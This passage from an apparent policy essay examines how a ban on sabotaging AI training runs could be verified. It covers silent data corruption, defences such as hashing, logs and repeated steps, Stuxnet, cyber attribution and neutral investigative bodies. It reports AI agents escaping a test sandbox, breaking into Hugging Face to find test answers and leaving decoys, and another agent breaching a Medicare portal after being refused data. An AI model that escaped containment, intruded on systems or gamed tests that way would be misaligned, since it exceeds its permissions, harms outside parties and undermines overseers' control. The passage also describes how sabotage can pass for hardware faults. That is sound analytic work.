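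These cases were all detected. To see what undetected faults might do, Altenbernd and colleagues deliberately flipped bits while training small models on a single GPU. Many of the faults hardly changed the model's loss, the standard measure of how badly it predicts, but all of them moved the weights away from those of a clean run. Some caused small, brief jumps in the loss that looked just like those in normal training. The experiment injected faults much more often than they occur in practice, so it does not show how much harm to expect. But *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), which used machines with real defects, also found that the weights could drift while the loss stayed about the same. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) concludes that reported incidents understate the damage.

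A saboteur could therefore pass off deliberate errors as silent corruption from faulty chips. The experimenters could measure the drift because they had a clean run for comparison, but the owner of a billion-dollar run does not have one. Deliberate corruption might still be recognizable by where the errors occur. Faulty chips cause errors only on the few machines that contain them, as with Meta's seven servers. If the same errors followed a piece of software from server to server, the chips would be an unlikely cause, though an ordinary software bug would produce the same pattern.

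### How many alarms would be real

Suppose that an investigator has a test for sabotage and applies it to every fault in a large run. Meta's team estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes, which makes about 10,000 faults in four months. Assume that one fault in 1,000 is sabotage, and that the test flags 80% of sabotage and 2% of ordinary faults. Ten of the 10,000 faults are then sabotage, and the test flags eight of them. It also flags about 200 of the 9,990 ordinary faults. Of the 208 flagged faults, only eight, or about 4%, are sabotage:

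0.8 × 0.001 / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.04

The test isn't a bad one. Its alarms are nearly all false because ordinary faults outnumber sabotage by 999 to one.

To find faulty chips while training the models described in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google repeated every step whose measurements looked suspicious, about 0.25% of all steps. Only 6% of the repeats revealed hardware corruption. Google could tolerate so many false alarms because repeating a step takes little time, but a government that retaliated over one would start a conflict.

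For a flag to mean that sabotage is more likely than not, the test would have to flag less than 0.08% of ordinary faults instead of 2%. Alternatively, the investigator could apply a second test to the 208 flagged faults. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would flag about six of the eight real cases and four of the 200 false ones, so about 62% of the faults flagged by both tests would be sabotage. But the mistakes may be related, because a saboteur who has carefully imitated a worn-out chip may fool both tests for the same reason.

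The assumed rate of sabotage matters just as much, and nobody knows the true one. A government that thinks one fault in 100 is sabotage should read the same flag as a 29% chance of an attack, while one that thinks the rate is one in 10,000 should read it as 0.4%. Two rivals could therefore accept every measurement and still disagree about what happened. A neutral third party could report only that its test is 40 times as likely to flag sabotage as an ordinary fault, and let each government supply its own starting assumption. The 40 would also be uncertain, because the investigator would have to measure the 80% detection rate on staged attacks, which may not resemble real ones.

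### What the defences can and cannot show

Developers can collect better evidence than a list of faults. The simplest is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one weight gives a completely different one. A developer could hash every checkpoint when saving it and deposit the hash with a neutral third party, which could not reconstruct the weights from it. If the developer later claimed that an intruder had altered a stored checkpoint, the third party could hash the file again and compare the two strings.

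Comparing a hash of the saved weights with one recorded when the developer saved them would show whether the file had changed since then, but not whether sabotage or a failing disk had changed it. It would also miss damage done before the save, such as an insider poisoning the training data a week earlier or a chip miscalculating an hour earlier. Similarly, comparing the copies of the weights that different chips hold during training misses errors that arise within a step, as Altenbernd and colleagues point out, because the chips then combine the wrong result with the right ones and every copy ends up equally wrong.

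Repeating part of the computation can catch such errors. When Google repeats a suspicious step, it compares checksums (short summaries of the intermediate results) from each chip. This identifies a faulty chip within minutes, which could take many hours on earlier runs. Meta runs the same short piece of training on many servers and looks for one that produces a different checkpoint. Such comparisons work only if the same inputs always give exactly the same output. GPUs do not normally guarantee this, partly because they may add numbers in a different order each time, which can change the rounding. To get identical outputs, Meta had to switch off some features that make training faster.

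An outside investigator could repeat a random sample of steps, provided the developer kept enough checkpoints and data. This would detect a long campaign more reliably than a single well-chosen change, which it would usually miss. Suppose an intruder corrupted 100 steps out of 100,000 and the investigator repeats 1,000. Each corrupted step has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 100 are left out is about 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and the investigator has a 63% chance of catching at least one. If the intruder corrupted only one step, the chance of catching it would be 1%.

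If repeating a training step gives a different answer, something went wrong the first time, but either a faulty chip or an intruder could be the cause. Some errors also don't recur when the step is repeated. ByteDance needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find machines that miscalculated only occasionally, and the chipmaker's own diagnostic tool detects only 70% of silent corruption. Matching answers show only that the same data and software give the same result, so they don't rule out poisoned data, which would affect both runs.

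Malware from 2005 shows why investigators should repeat training steps on a separate system. *fast16* (2026), by SentinelLABS, the research arm of an American security company, describes a program that quietly altered the results of high-precision calculations, apparently in engineering and physics software. Checking the results on an independent computer would have exposed the errors, but fast16 could spread across a facility's network so that its computers all produced the same wrong answer. One of its files had been in a public malware database for nearly ten years, and almost no antivirus program recognised it. SentinelLABS could not identify all the programs fast16 targeted, so the damage it did, if any, remains unknown. It is the closest known precedent for corrupting a training run, because it targeted the calculation itself. An investigator who repeats training steps on the developer's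 own cluster, with the developer's own software, could reproduce the corrupted result and miss the sabotage.

Tamper-evident logs make it possible to detect later changes to the record of what people and programs did. Each entry includes the hash of the one before, and the system regularly sends the latest hash to an outside party. Anyone who later deletes or rewrites an entry breaks the chain from that point on. Such a log would have made it harder for the rogue agents that broke into Hugging Face to alter the record of their intrusion. It would not have stopped them from adding false entries as they went, because hashing doesn't check whether an entry is true.

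A log also cannot show events the system didn't record, or the intention behind those it did. ByteDance's engineers interrupted jobs 9,582 times in three months to change code or data. If an insider with a valid password had made one more change to sabotage a run, the log would have shown an authorised engineer doing ordinary work. To recognise the sabotage, an investigator would have to read the change and understand its effect on the model, but the company might regard that code as one of its most valuable secrets.

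### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-documented sabotage that passed for malfunction. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the kind of uranium needed for reactors and bombs. An early version of the worm, active by late 2007, could have wrecked up to 30 centrifuges in a group of 164 by interfering with the flow of gas, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1*. A later version changed the speed of the centrifuges for less than an hour at a time, waited about 27 days between attacks, and switched off the warnings that should have alerted the operators.

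Stuxnet stayed hidden for about two and a half years before an accident exposed it. According to Encyclopedia.pub, a programming error let the worm spread beyond Natanz through an engineer's computer, and the security company VirusBlokAda identified it in mid-June 2010. Ralph Langner, a control-systems expert, estimated in an analysis quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. A saboteur of AI training would have less concealing to do, because large clusters already fail many times a day.

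The damage Stuxnet did to Iran's Natanz enrichment plant is still an estimate. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) used inspectors' reports to estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak. That is a large number for a few months, but officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, said that up to 10% of the machines could break in a normal year. The Institute for Science and International Security, which published the paper, later estimated that Iran had also lost about 1,000 centrifuges to routine breakage, according to Iran Times. The damage was not visible in the plant's output either, since it produced more enriched uranium in those months.

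Albright and colleagues called their assessment preliminary. They considered that the centrifuges in the worst-affected part of the Natanz plant might have been badly made, though this did not explain why the machines had run for so long before failing. Their best evidence for sabotage came from Stuxnet's code rather than from the breakages. One of the speeds written into the code was 1,064 hertz, which a government official had told them in 2008 was the normal speed of Iran's centrifuges. Even so, they could not confirm that the plant used the motor controllers Stuxnet was built to attack.

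Throughout the sabotage, neutral inspectors from the IAEA counted the centrifuges every few months, and their cameras recorded Iran dismantling more than 10% of them, according to a Washington Post report summarised by Daily Alert. But Iran had never let the agency examine the control equipment closely enough to learn its exact type, so the inspectors could see that centrifuges were disappearing but could not examine the system that was destroying them. An inspector allowed to count failed GPUs but not to examine the software that ran them would be in the same position.

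Iran did not ask anyone to investigate the Stuxnet attack. In November 2010, the head of its atomic energy organisation, Ali Akbar Salehi, claimed that his staff had stopped the virus before it could do harm. Within a week, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that it had caused problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges. A government may prefer to hide a successful attack so as not to look weak or reveal how its plant works, and an AI company also has to worry about its investors. If investigators are allowed to act only when the victim complains, some sabotage will go unexamined even after the victim has found it.

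## Tracing an attack to a state

A victim that has found sabotage in its training run, and is willing to admit it, must still establish who did it. Investigators first use traces in the damaged systems to try to identify the operator, the person or group that carried out the attack. They then look for a link between the operator and a government, and lawyers decide whether that link makes the state legally responsible. After a missile strike, investigators may be able to settle most of this within days from radar tracks and debris. Cyber sabotage is harder to trace, and an accusation can fail at any step.

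### From traces to an operator

A cyberattack can leave behind the malicious program, the addresses of the servers that controlled it, and records of the passwords the intruders used and the hours they worked. Investigators rarely catch attackers in the act, so they reconstruct the intrusion from these traces and compare the methods with those of known hacking groups (Kuehn 2023). A match is the strongest evidence when it involves something outsiders could not easily copy, such as an unpublished program that has appeared in only one group's attacks, and weak evidence when it involves ordinary tools that any competent group might choose.

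Nobody holds all of this evidence. The victim has its own network logs, hosting companies know who rented the servers, and security companies keep collections of earlier malware. AI companies now hold some too. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* reports that in November 2025 Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had got around the safeguards of its coding tool, Claude Code. In testimony to a US congressional commission, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) points out that Americans know of such Chinese operations because the attackers used Anthropic's models. Attackers who ran a freely downloadable model on their own chips would leave no records with an AI company.

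Each holder also has a reason to keep its evidence secret. A laboratory's logs would show a rival how its cluster works, a hosting company owes its customers confidentiality, and a security company sells what it knows.

### From an operator to a state

If the traces lead to a small hacking firm in the rival's capital, investigators still have to find out whether the firm was working on government orders, selling to the highest bidder or acting on its own. They would want payment records, messages that contain orders, or a witness from inside the firm. Herbert Lin of Stanford's Hoover Institution notes that attribution draws on informants, intercepted communications, history and geopolitics as well as technical forensics. An intercepted order would be close to proof, but publishing it would show the rival which channel was being monitored, and the rival would stop using it. Governments therefore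 often withhold their best evidence of a state's involvement.

States can exploit this by delegating attacks to hackers outside the government. *Honing Cyber Attribution*, a paper on such delegation, argues that states are likely to be behind these attacks under much narrower conditions than most people assume. Investigators could avoid some false accusations by checking for those conditions as well as examining the technical traces. This would help shorten a list of suspects, but it would show only that a government had reason to hire hackers, not that it hired the ones who carried out the attack.

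Governments and security companies sometimes summarise secret evidence by saying how confident they are. The security company Sophos uses a scale adapted from the American intelligence agencies. Its *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* ties "high confidence" to consistent, high-quality reports from several sources, with few gaps. Analysts make this judgement about their own evidence, and readers who cannot see the evidence cannot check it. *Official public political attribution of cyber operations*, a comparison of several countries by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that states' official accusations included technical evidence only sometimes and a level of confidence in only a few cases.

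### From involvement to legal responsibility

A government can publicly accuse a rival without meeting any legal standard. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco et al., 2025) calls this political attribution and stresses that it cannot by itself justify countermeasures. Countermeasures require that the wrongful act be attributable to the state under the International Law Commission's articles. Two Chinese and two European lawyers wrote the paper, and their agreement on the rules is some evidence that the rules are not a Western invention.

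Under the articles, a state is responsible for what its armed forces and intelligence agencies do in an official capacity, even if they disobey orders. Chen and colleagues give the example of a military officer who uses official equipment to disable another country's power grid without permission. If such an officer sabotaged a training cluster, the state would be responsible even if it disowned the officer, but not if the officer had hacked the cluster purely for private profit. A state is also responsible for companies that exercise governmental powers under its law.

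Private hackers are harder to tie to a state, because the state must have instructed, directed or controlled them. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice required "effective control" of the operation in question. The United States had paid, armed and trained the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but the court held that this did not make it responsible for everything they did. Bank records showing that a ministry paid a hacking firm might therefore not convince a court that the ministry directed a particular attack.

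A sabotage ban could lower this bar by making each party responsible for any attack by a group it pays. It would also need to specify how certain an investigator must be, because states have never agreed on a standard of proof for cyberattacks. A low standard would help investigators catch more saboteurs, but would also lead to more false accusations between two nuclear powers.

### Volt Typhoon

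The United States and China dispute whether the hacking group that Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon works for the Chinese state. Microsoft named the group in May 2023 and said it had been targeting critical infrastructure in Guam and elsewhere in the United States since mid-2021, as quoted in Check Your Fact's *FACT CHECK* (2024). The public accusation thus came almost two years after the activity began. A 2013 report by the security company Mandiant, which linked the hacking group APT1 to the Chinese government, was also "years in the making", according to Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary*.

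The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, published an advisory on Volt Typhoon's methods at the same time as Microsoft published its own account. The group relied largely on tools already installed on its victims' computers, which left investigators little distinctive malware to compare. Global Times reported the Chinese objection that Microsoft and the agencies had called the group Chinese and state-sponsored "without offering any attribution details".

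China responded with its own attribution in April 2024, when its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and two partners concluded that Volt Typhoon had more in common with ransomware gangs, which lock up data and demand payment. Global Times reported their claim that American agencies were promoting a false story to get bigger budgets from Congress, and the foreign ministry cited the findings the same day. A second report in July claimed that the Five Eyes had fabricated the evidence.

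Western companies whose research the Chinese center had used later rejected its conclusions. The Record's *Beijing accused of misusing Western research* reports that Trellix accused the center of misrepresenting its work. The center had also claimed, citing an anonymous insider, that an American intelligence agency pressed another company, ThreatMon, to recall a report on a ransomware group. The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims* reports ThreatMon's reply that the center had completely mischaracterised its edits to the report. A third Chinese report accused the United States of hacking other countries with tools that leave misleading traces. SentinelOne's *China's Influence Ops* interpreted that report as an attempt to provoke debate over American surveillance law and push Microsoft products out of Chinese government offices.

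China's ransomware theory is weak, because the companies it relied on reject it. But its complaint about the missing details is reasonable, because the published advisory helped network owners look for the group without letting an outsider check who employed it. A neutral third party with only these documents could have dismissed the ransomware theory, but would have had to take the link to Beijing largely on trust.

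Scholars in both countries had recognised the problem a year before Microsoft named Volt Typhoon. *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022) brought together the Carnegie Endowment in Washington and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. The Chinese and European lawyers also want governments to avoid poorly supported public accusations, according to GCSP, the Geneva centre that published their report. Under a sabotage ban, a government that followed this advice might have to choose between revealing an intelligence source and staying silent about a breach.

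### Planted evidence

China's third report raises the possibility of a false flag, in which an attacker plants traces that incriminate someone else. Any investigator would have to take this seriously. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained a fragment copied from the tools of a North Korean group. Researchers noticed that the fragment did not fit the rest of the file, and in October 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

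A simple calculation shows how much the mere possibility of planting weakens a trace. Say that only two states could have sabotaged a training run: A, the victim's partner in the ban, and B, a third country that would profit from a quarrel between them. Before examining the malware, investigators put the odds at 7 to 3 against A, a 70% chance that A did it. They then find a piece of code that they would expect to see in 50% of attacks by A but only 10% of attacks by B. The trace is five times likelier if A is guilty, so the new odds are

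7 × 0.5 : 3 × 0.1 = 3.5 : 0.3

or about a 92% chance that A did it.

Now assume that B would deliberately plant this code in 30% of its attacks. In the other 70%, the code would still turn up 10% of the time, so the chance of finding it after an attack by B rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. The odds become

7 × 0.5 : 3 × 0.37 = 3.5 : 1.11

or about 76%. The code has barely moved the investigators from their starting point of 70%. If B would plant it more than about 44% of the time, finding it would actually be evidence against B.

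Nobody can measure how often B would plant the code, and A has an incentive to claim that the figure is high. The investigators would do better to look for evidence that B could hardly fake, such as a hosting company's payment records or an intercepted order. If B could plant such evidence only 2% of the time and the other figures stayed the same, the chance that A was guilty would be 91%. But holders of evidence are least willing to show the kind that is hardest to fake.

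### Attacks that no government ordered

The calculation also assumes that a government was behind the attack. In the summer of 2026, AI agents twice broke into outside systems without any government's orders.

The July break-in at Hugging Face began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents escaped the isolated test environment onto the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. They were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI called their actions "unintended", and a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Fortune (2026) reported.

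Hugging Face quickly found out how the intrusion had worked, but not who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion. Using AI, the company's staff had reconstructed the events from more than 17,000 log entries within hours and separated real damage from decoys. But they did not know which model had powered the agents, and they named no operator.

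OpenAI was also still unaware of its own part in the attack when it contacted Hugging Face about it that same day, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some passwords that an internal investigation had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the intruders had used them, and OpenAI realised that the intruders were its own agents. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July, ten days after the break-in began. Attribution was faster than for Volt Typhoon because the operator came forward.

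The Australian case took much longer. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, after the portal refused it some information. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI told the government on 10 September by emailing an address for public tip-offs. Staff first saw the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived.

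Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the intrusion on 24 September, 14 weeks after it happened. The agent had accessed non-public files but apparently no personal information, and the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, was helping to investigate, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI said it had spent the weeks between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Ministers were angry about the delay but considered the damage relatively minor.

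Australia is an American ally, and the portal held little of value. If officials in Beijing had found the July traces in a Chinese training cluster, they might not have known at first that the software was American. But the previously unknown software flaws, stolen passwords and decoys would have given them good reason to suspect a hostile intelligence service. Before July 2026, a runaway test at a private company would have seemed far-fetched. If they had found an intrusion like the Australian one on the day it happened, they would have had almost twelve weeks to act on their suspicion before OpenAI's email arrived.

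### What counts as proof of intent

OpenAI's admission might not have calmed them. The traces at Hugging Face could show what the agents did, but would probably look much the same if someone in Washington had ordered the operation. The proof that nobody had ordered it was in OpenAI's own records, such as the instructions to the agents and the design of the test.

OpenAI brought in outsiders to examine the July incident. The security company CrowdStrike checked key findings, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research assessed how the agents behaved. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. That excluded the warning signs OpenAI had missed weeks earlier, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes. The limit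 may have been practical, but a rival government would hardly accept three American organisations as neutral investigators when the suspect had chosen them and limited two of them to one week.

A government could also use incidents like these as an excuse. It could order a laboratory to attack a rival's cluster and then call the attack a failed test. Tamper-evident logs could show that nobody had rewritten the instructions later, but they would not show whether someone had designed the test to go wrong from the start.

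The law has not settled when a state is responsible for an attack carried out by an automated system. Chen and colleagues warn that such systems can obscure the human agency that state responsibility has traditionally required. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a paper on defensive AI agents, raises a similar problem for cyber norms, which presume that a person intended the action. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence, causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) suggests judging operations by their effects, their causes and whether someone could reasonably have foreseen the harm, instead of reconstructing what decision-makers intended.

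This would make an investigator's work easier. At Hugging Face, the effects and the cause are known, and the missed warnings suggest that OpenAI could have foreseen some of the danger. But a government can't necessarily foresee everything its companies can, and OpenAI is not an organ of the American state. The drafters of a ban would still have to decide whether states are responsible for accidents at their AI companies.

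A ban could separate the duty to repair damage from the penalty for sabotage. Each state would have to report any break-in by its companies' agents, preserve the records and pay for the damage, whether or not anyone had intended it. Penalties would apply only if an investigator found that the state had ordered the attack. The victim would get compensation without proving intent, and the other government could admit an accident without confessing to sabotage. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could carry the warning, but only after the company had noticed the break-in and told its own government. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the break-in and at least another 29 to tell the victim.

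## Neutral bodies that could investigate and judge

Even when a company reports a break-in promptly, its government and the accused government may still disagree about who ordered the attack, and no international body has the job of deciding. *An International Attribution Mechanism for Hostile Cyber Operations* (Shany and Schmitt, 2020) traces neutral fact-finding to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. A year earlier, the American battleship *Maine* had blown up in Havana harbour, and the United States had gone to war with Spain. An American naval inquiry blamed a mine, though some later investigators thought a fire in the ship's coal store was more likely. At The Hague, the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed international commissions of inquiry. He thought a voluntary investigation could prevent inflammatory stories about the cause of a dispute and give governments time to resolve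 it.

Britain and Russia tested the idea five years later. In October 1904, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Fishermen died, and people in Britain talked of war. The two governments gave the case to five admirals, one each from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria-Hungary. About four months after the shooting, the admirals reported that there had been no torpedo boats, and Russia paid £66,000 in compensation.

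A neutral third party could hardly have produced a better result, and the incident began with a false alarm, which could also happen after a failed training run. But Russia never denied firing, so the admirals only had to judge whether it had a good reason. A state accused of sabotaging a training run would normally deny having done anything.

### Three proposals

Between 2014 and 2017, three American organisations proposed bodies that could deal with such denials in cyberspace. *Confidence-Building Measures in Cyberspace* (Healey, Mallery and colleagues, 2014), written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, proposed a council of states. In 2016, Microsoft proposed a mixed public and private organisation. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, proposed a consortium with no government members. Microsoft paid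 for the study, according to CyberScoop's *International nonprofit would ease work of cyber-attribution*. The table draws on *Stateless Attribution*, on Shany and Schmitt, and on a comparison in *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution* (Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues).

| Proposal | Members | Evidence | Decision | Effect of a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council | States | Joint investigations by states, sometimes with private help | States seek a consensus | Advice on de-escalation, or referral to a political body or court |
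| Microsoft | Experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society | The experts' own technical investigation; they also review other bodies' claims | Experts seek a consensus | A report, public only in certain cases |
| RAND | 20 to 40 experts from companies, universities and research organisations | The victim's data, plus whatever others volunteer | Consensus if possible, otherwise majority and minority opinions, with a stated level of confidence | A public report without recommendations |

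The Atlantic Council's body would do little against covert sabotage. Grindal and colleagues note that it would handle only cyberattacks that reach the legal level of armed conflict, and an intruder who quietly corrupts a model's weights would almost certainly stay below that level. A Russian think tank's proposal fits a sabotage ban better in this respect because it would create an international cyber court for all conflicts between governments, however minor.

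Microsoft's plan to keep some findings private could help when a company's runaway AI agent is responsible, because the government concerned could pay compensation without public humiliation. Privacy could also help a guilty government hide the findings. Microsoft modelled its proposal on the IAEA, but Grindal and colleagues see a contradiction, because governments fund and run the IAEA while Microsoft wanted companies and civil society to take part.

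RAND's design is the most detailed of the three. Only the victim could ask for an investigation, and the consortium would choose which requests to accept. Davis and colleagues suggest letting a minority of members accept a case, as four of the nine justices can at the US Supreme Court. A team, often of fewer than ten people, would examine the technical evidence. Other members would then challenge its draft findings to expose mistakes. The parties concerned would have a fixed period before publication to reply or submit more evidence.

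Davis and colleagues argue for leaving governments out of the body because they withhold the evidence for their accusations, make accusations for political purposes, and would steer the body away from cases that might expose their own operations. The Internet Governance Project (2017), Grindal and colleagues' research group, drew a parallel with the running of the internet, where similar reasons have favoured organisations independent of states.

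Some evidence suggests that experts can identify culprits without governments' help. Grindal and colleagues reviewed 82 state-sponsored incidents from between 2016 and early 2018. Private organisations alone publicly named a culprit in 48 of them, governments alone in 15, both in seven, and nobody in the remaining 12. However, the private category includes news media, and the count doesn't show how many of the accusations were right.

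Davis and colleagues describe two cases that show the limits of private evidence. In 2016, the security company CrowdStrike linked a theft of files from the Democratic National Committee to two groups it associated with Russian intelligence. Part of the evidence was a self-deletion function called "seppuku", which had appeared under the same name in earlier malware. The US government, not CrowdStrike, blamed Russia's most senior officials, and it published no evidence for this. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, a coalition of security companies connected the malware to a known group of hackers but did not accuse North Korea. A body without governments could therefore probably identify the hackers who sabotaged a training run, but it would often be unable to prove who gave the orders, which determines whether the ban was breached.

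RAND's experts would also have no right to enter buildings or demand records. Davis and colleagues accepted this because they expected no cybersecurity treaty soon and did not want to wait years for the major powers to agree. A sabotage ban would be an agreement between states, so its parties could give investigators these powers. The strongest neutral body would therefore combine RAND's independent experts with treaty rights of access, a duty on every party to preserve records, and a standard of proof fixed in advance.

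### Why no such body exists

Shany and Schmitt used workshops with diplomats, lawyers and technical experts, partly funded by the Dutch foreign ministry, to investigate the lack of progress toward an international attribution body. They concluded that states with strong cyber capabilities have little interest in such a body because they already have their own investigators, spies and allies, and can punish an attacker without anyone's approval. Some also fear that clearer law would restrain only the states that obey it. This reasoning applies best to the United States and China.

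Governments are also unlikely to welcome the body RAND proposes, because they would have little influence over it and can hire private companies to do similar work. Funding is another obstacle, and Grindal and colleagues ask why a country would finance an organisation that might expose its own spying. Davis and colleagues suggest technology companies as one source of funds, but under a sabotage ban those companies would include the cluster owners whose complaints the body would have to judge.

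The states most interested in a neutral body are those that depend heavily on computers but cannot investigate attacks on them. Shany and Schmitt think a neutral finding would also help a victim persuade other states to join it in condemning or sanctioning the attacker. The United States or China might therefore value such a body even if its own intelligence agencies already knew who was responsible. A German or Brazilian government that distrusts American intelligence might still act on the findings of independent experts.

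These efforts did produce one institution, the CyberPeace Institute, which Microsoft, Mastercard and the Hewlett Foundation set up in 2019. Shany and Schmitt regard it more as a source of information for others who attribute attacks than as an attribution body itself. In 2018, ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, proposed a network of organisations that would review each other's attributions, but the proposal gained little momentum. The foundation wrote that investigators must attribute violations "beyond reasonable doubt", the standard of a criminal trial. Few cyber investigations could meet that standard when linking an attack to a government.

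The United Nations has gone further in building a forum, but not in building a body that could investigate. All its members endorsed the 2015 cyber norms in 2021. CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* calls the framework politically binding but says agreement on norms alone has not been enough. In July 2025, members agreed to replace a series of temporary working groups with a permanent "Global Mechanism" on information security, which was due to hold its first organisational meeting by March 2026. It consists of meetings of all members, two thematic groups and a review every five years.

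The Global Mechanism has no mandate to investigate attacks or name culprits. States could use it to negotiate a norm on AI training, but it decides by consensus, so either the United States or China can block a proposal. The UN also keeps a directory of official contacts that governments can use to ask each other about an incident, but the government asked need not give a useful answer.

### What happened when the OPCW named culprits

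The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is the closest working example of the body a sabotage ban would need. It oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons, and for most of its history it established only whether someone had used them. In 2018, its laboratories confirmed which nerve agent had poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, but the OPCW did not report who was responsible.

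In 2015, during the Syrian civil war, the UN Security Council, with Russia's support, created a joint UN–OPCW mechanism to identify the people and governments behind chemical attacks there. The mechanism blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and Islamic State for two. Its most serious finding was that Syria had used the nerve agent sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017.

Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the mechanism two days before that finding came out, then vetoed further attempts in November, and the mechanism ceased to exist. Russia objected that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun and had taken no samples at the airbase from which the attack allegedly came. The investigators considered the town too dangerous and thought they had enough other evidence. Russia's objection to their method was reasonable, but closing the only body that could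 have collected better evidence did not address it.

OPCW members replaced the mechanism without going back to the Security Council. In June 2018, they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia and China voted against. The resulting Investigation and Identification Team could examine cases where an OPCW mission had found use or probable use of chemical weapons and where the UN–OPCW mechanism had not reached a conclusion. Its standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is common in international fact-finding and lower than the standard for a criminal conviction.

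Syria refused to let the team in, so the investigators worked from interviews, satellite images, munition fragments and samples that others had collected, and they commissioned independent laboratories. In their first three reports, between 2020 and 2023, they blamed the Syrian air force for attacks in Ltamenah, Saraqib and Douma. In a fourth, in 2024, they blamed Islamic State for an attack in Marea. After the first two reports, OPCW members voted by 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights.

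Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame and that the 2018 vote had in effect rewritten the treaty. The argument has some substance, because the treaty does not expressly let OPCW staff name culprits, although it does let members act together to ensure compliance. The drafters of a sabotage ban could avoid this dispute by stating in the text that investigators may name culprits. Russia also complained that the team worked from a distance and relied on opponents of the Syrian government. This complaint is weaker, because Syria had kept the investigators out.

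After their doubts leaked, Russia drew heavy attention to two former OPCW inspectors who disputed an earlier report on Douma. The OPCW replied that neither had seen all the evidence. Under RAND's rule that members publish their minority opinions, the disagreement would still have occurred, but readers could have compared both arguments from the start, and a leak would have revealed less.

The OPCW had two advantages that investigators of AI sabotage would lack. First, Syria had surrendered its declared stockpile in 2013 and 2014, so laboratories could compare sarin from the attacks with ingredients from it, and they found a match. No state will give a neutral body its secret malware for comparison. Second, the OPCW has more than 190 member states, enough to outvote Syria and its allies. If only the United States and China sign a sabotage ban, neither can outvote the other. They would have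 to bring in other states or let the experts reach and publish findings without a vote by governments.

### A complaint from start to finish

Suppose the United States, China and 20 other states have signed a ban and set up a permanent team of investigators in Geneva. At a cluster in Texas, a model has been getting worse for three weeks. Engineers find an unexplained change in the software that passes numbers between chips, and American officials suspect China. An American complaint would then go through eight steps.

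1. The company sets aside the affected machines, checkpoints and logs, and informs its government. It can end the case here by restarting the machines or by saying nothing to protect its share price.

2. The American government files a complaint. It may prefer silence, either to hide how it discovered the intruder or because it plans to retaliate without an outsider's permission. Under RAND's rules the victim could file, but Davis and colleagues leave open who the victim is when an attack hurts a company, its customers and a state at once. The ban should let the company file if the government will not.

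3. The investigators decide whether to take the case. If the decision needed the approval of all member states, China could stop it. If a third of the experts were enough, China could not.

4. Investigators go to Texas and try to establish whether the change was sabotage or an engineer's mistake. The company can limit what they see, though a company that hides too much will weaken its own complaint.

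5. The intruder's connection leads to a rented server in another country. Investigators need the hosting company's customer records, and the local government can refuse or delay. The Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, helps its members share digital evidence across borders, but China has not joined it. The sabotage ban would need a similar duty of its own, which would still not bind countries outside it.

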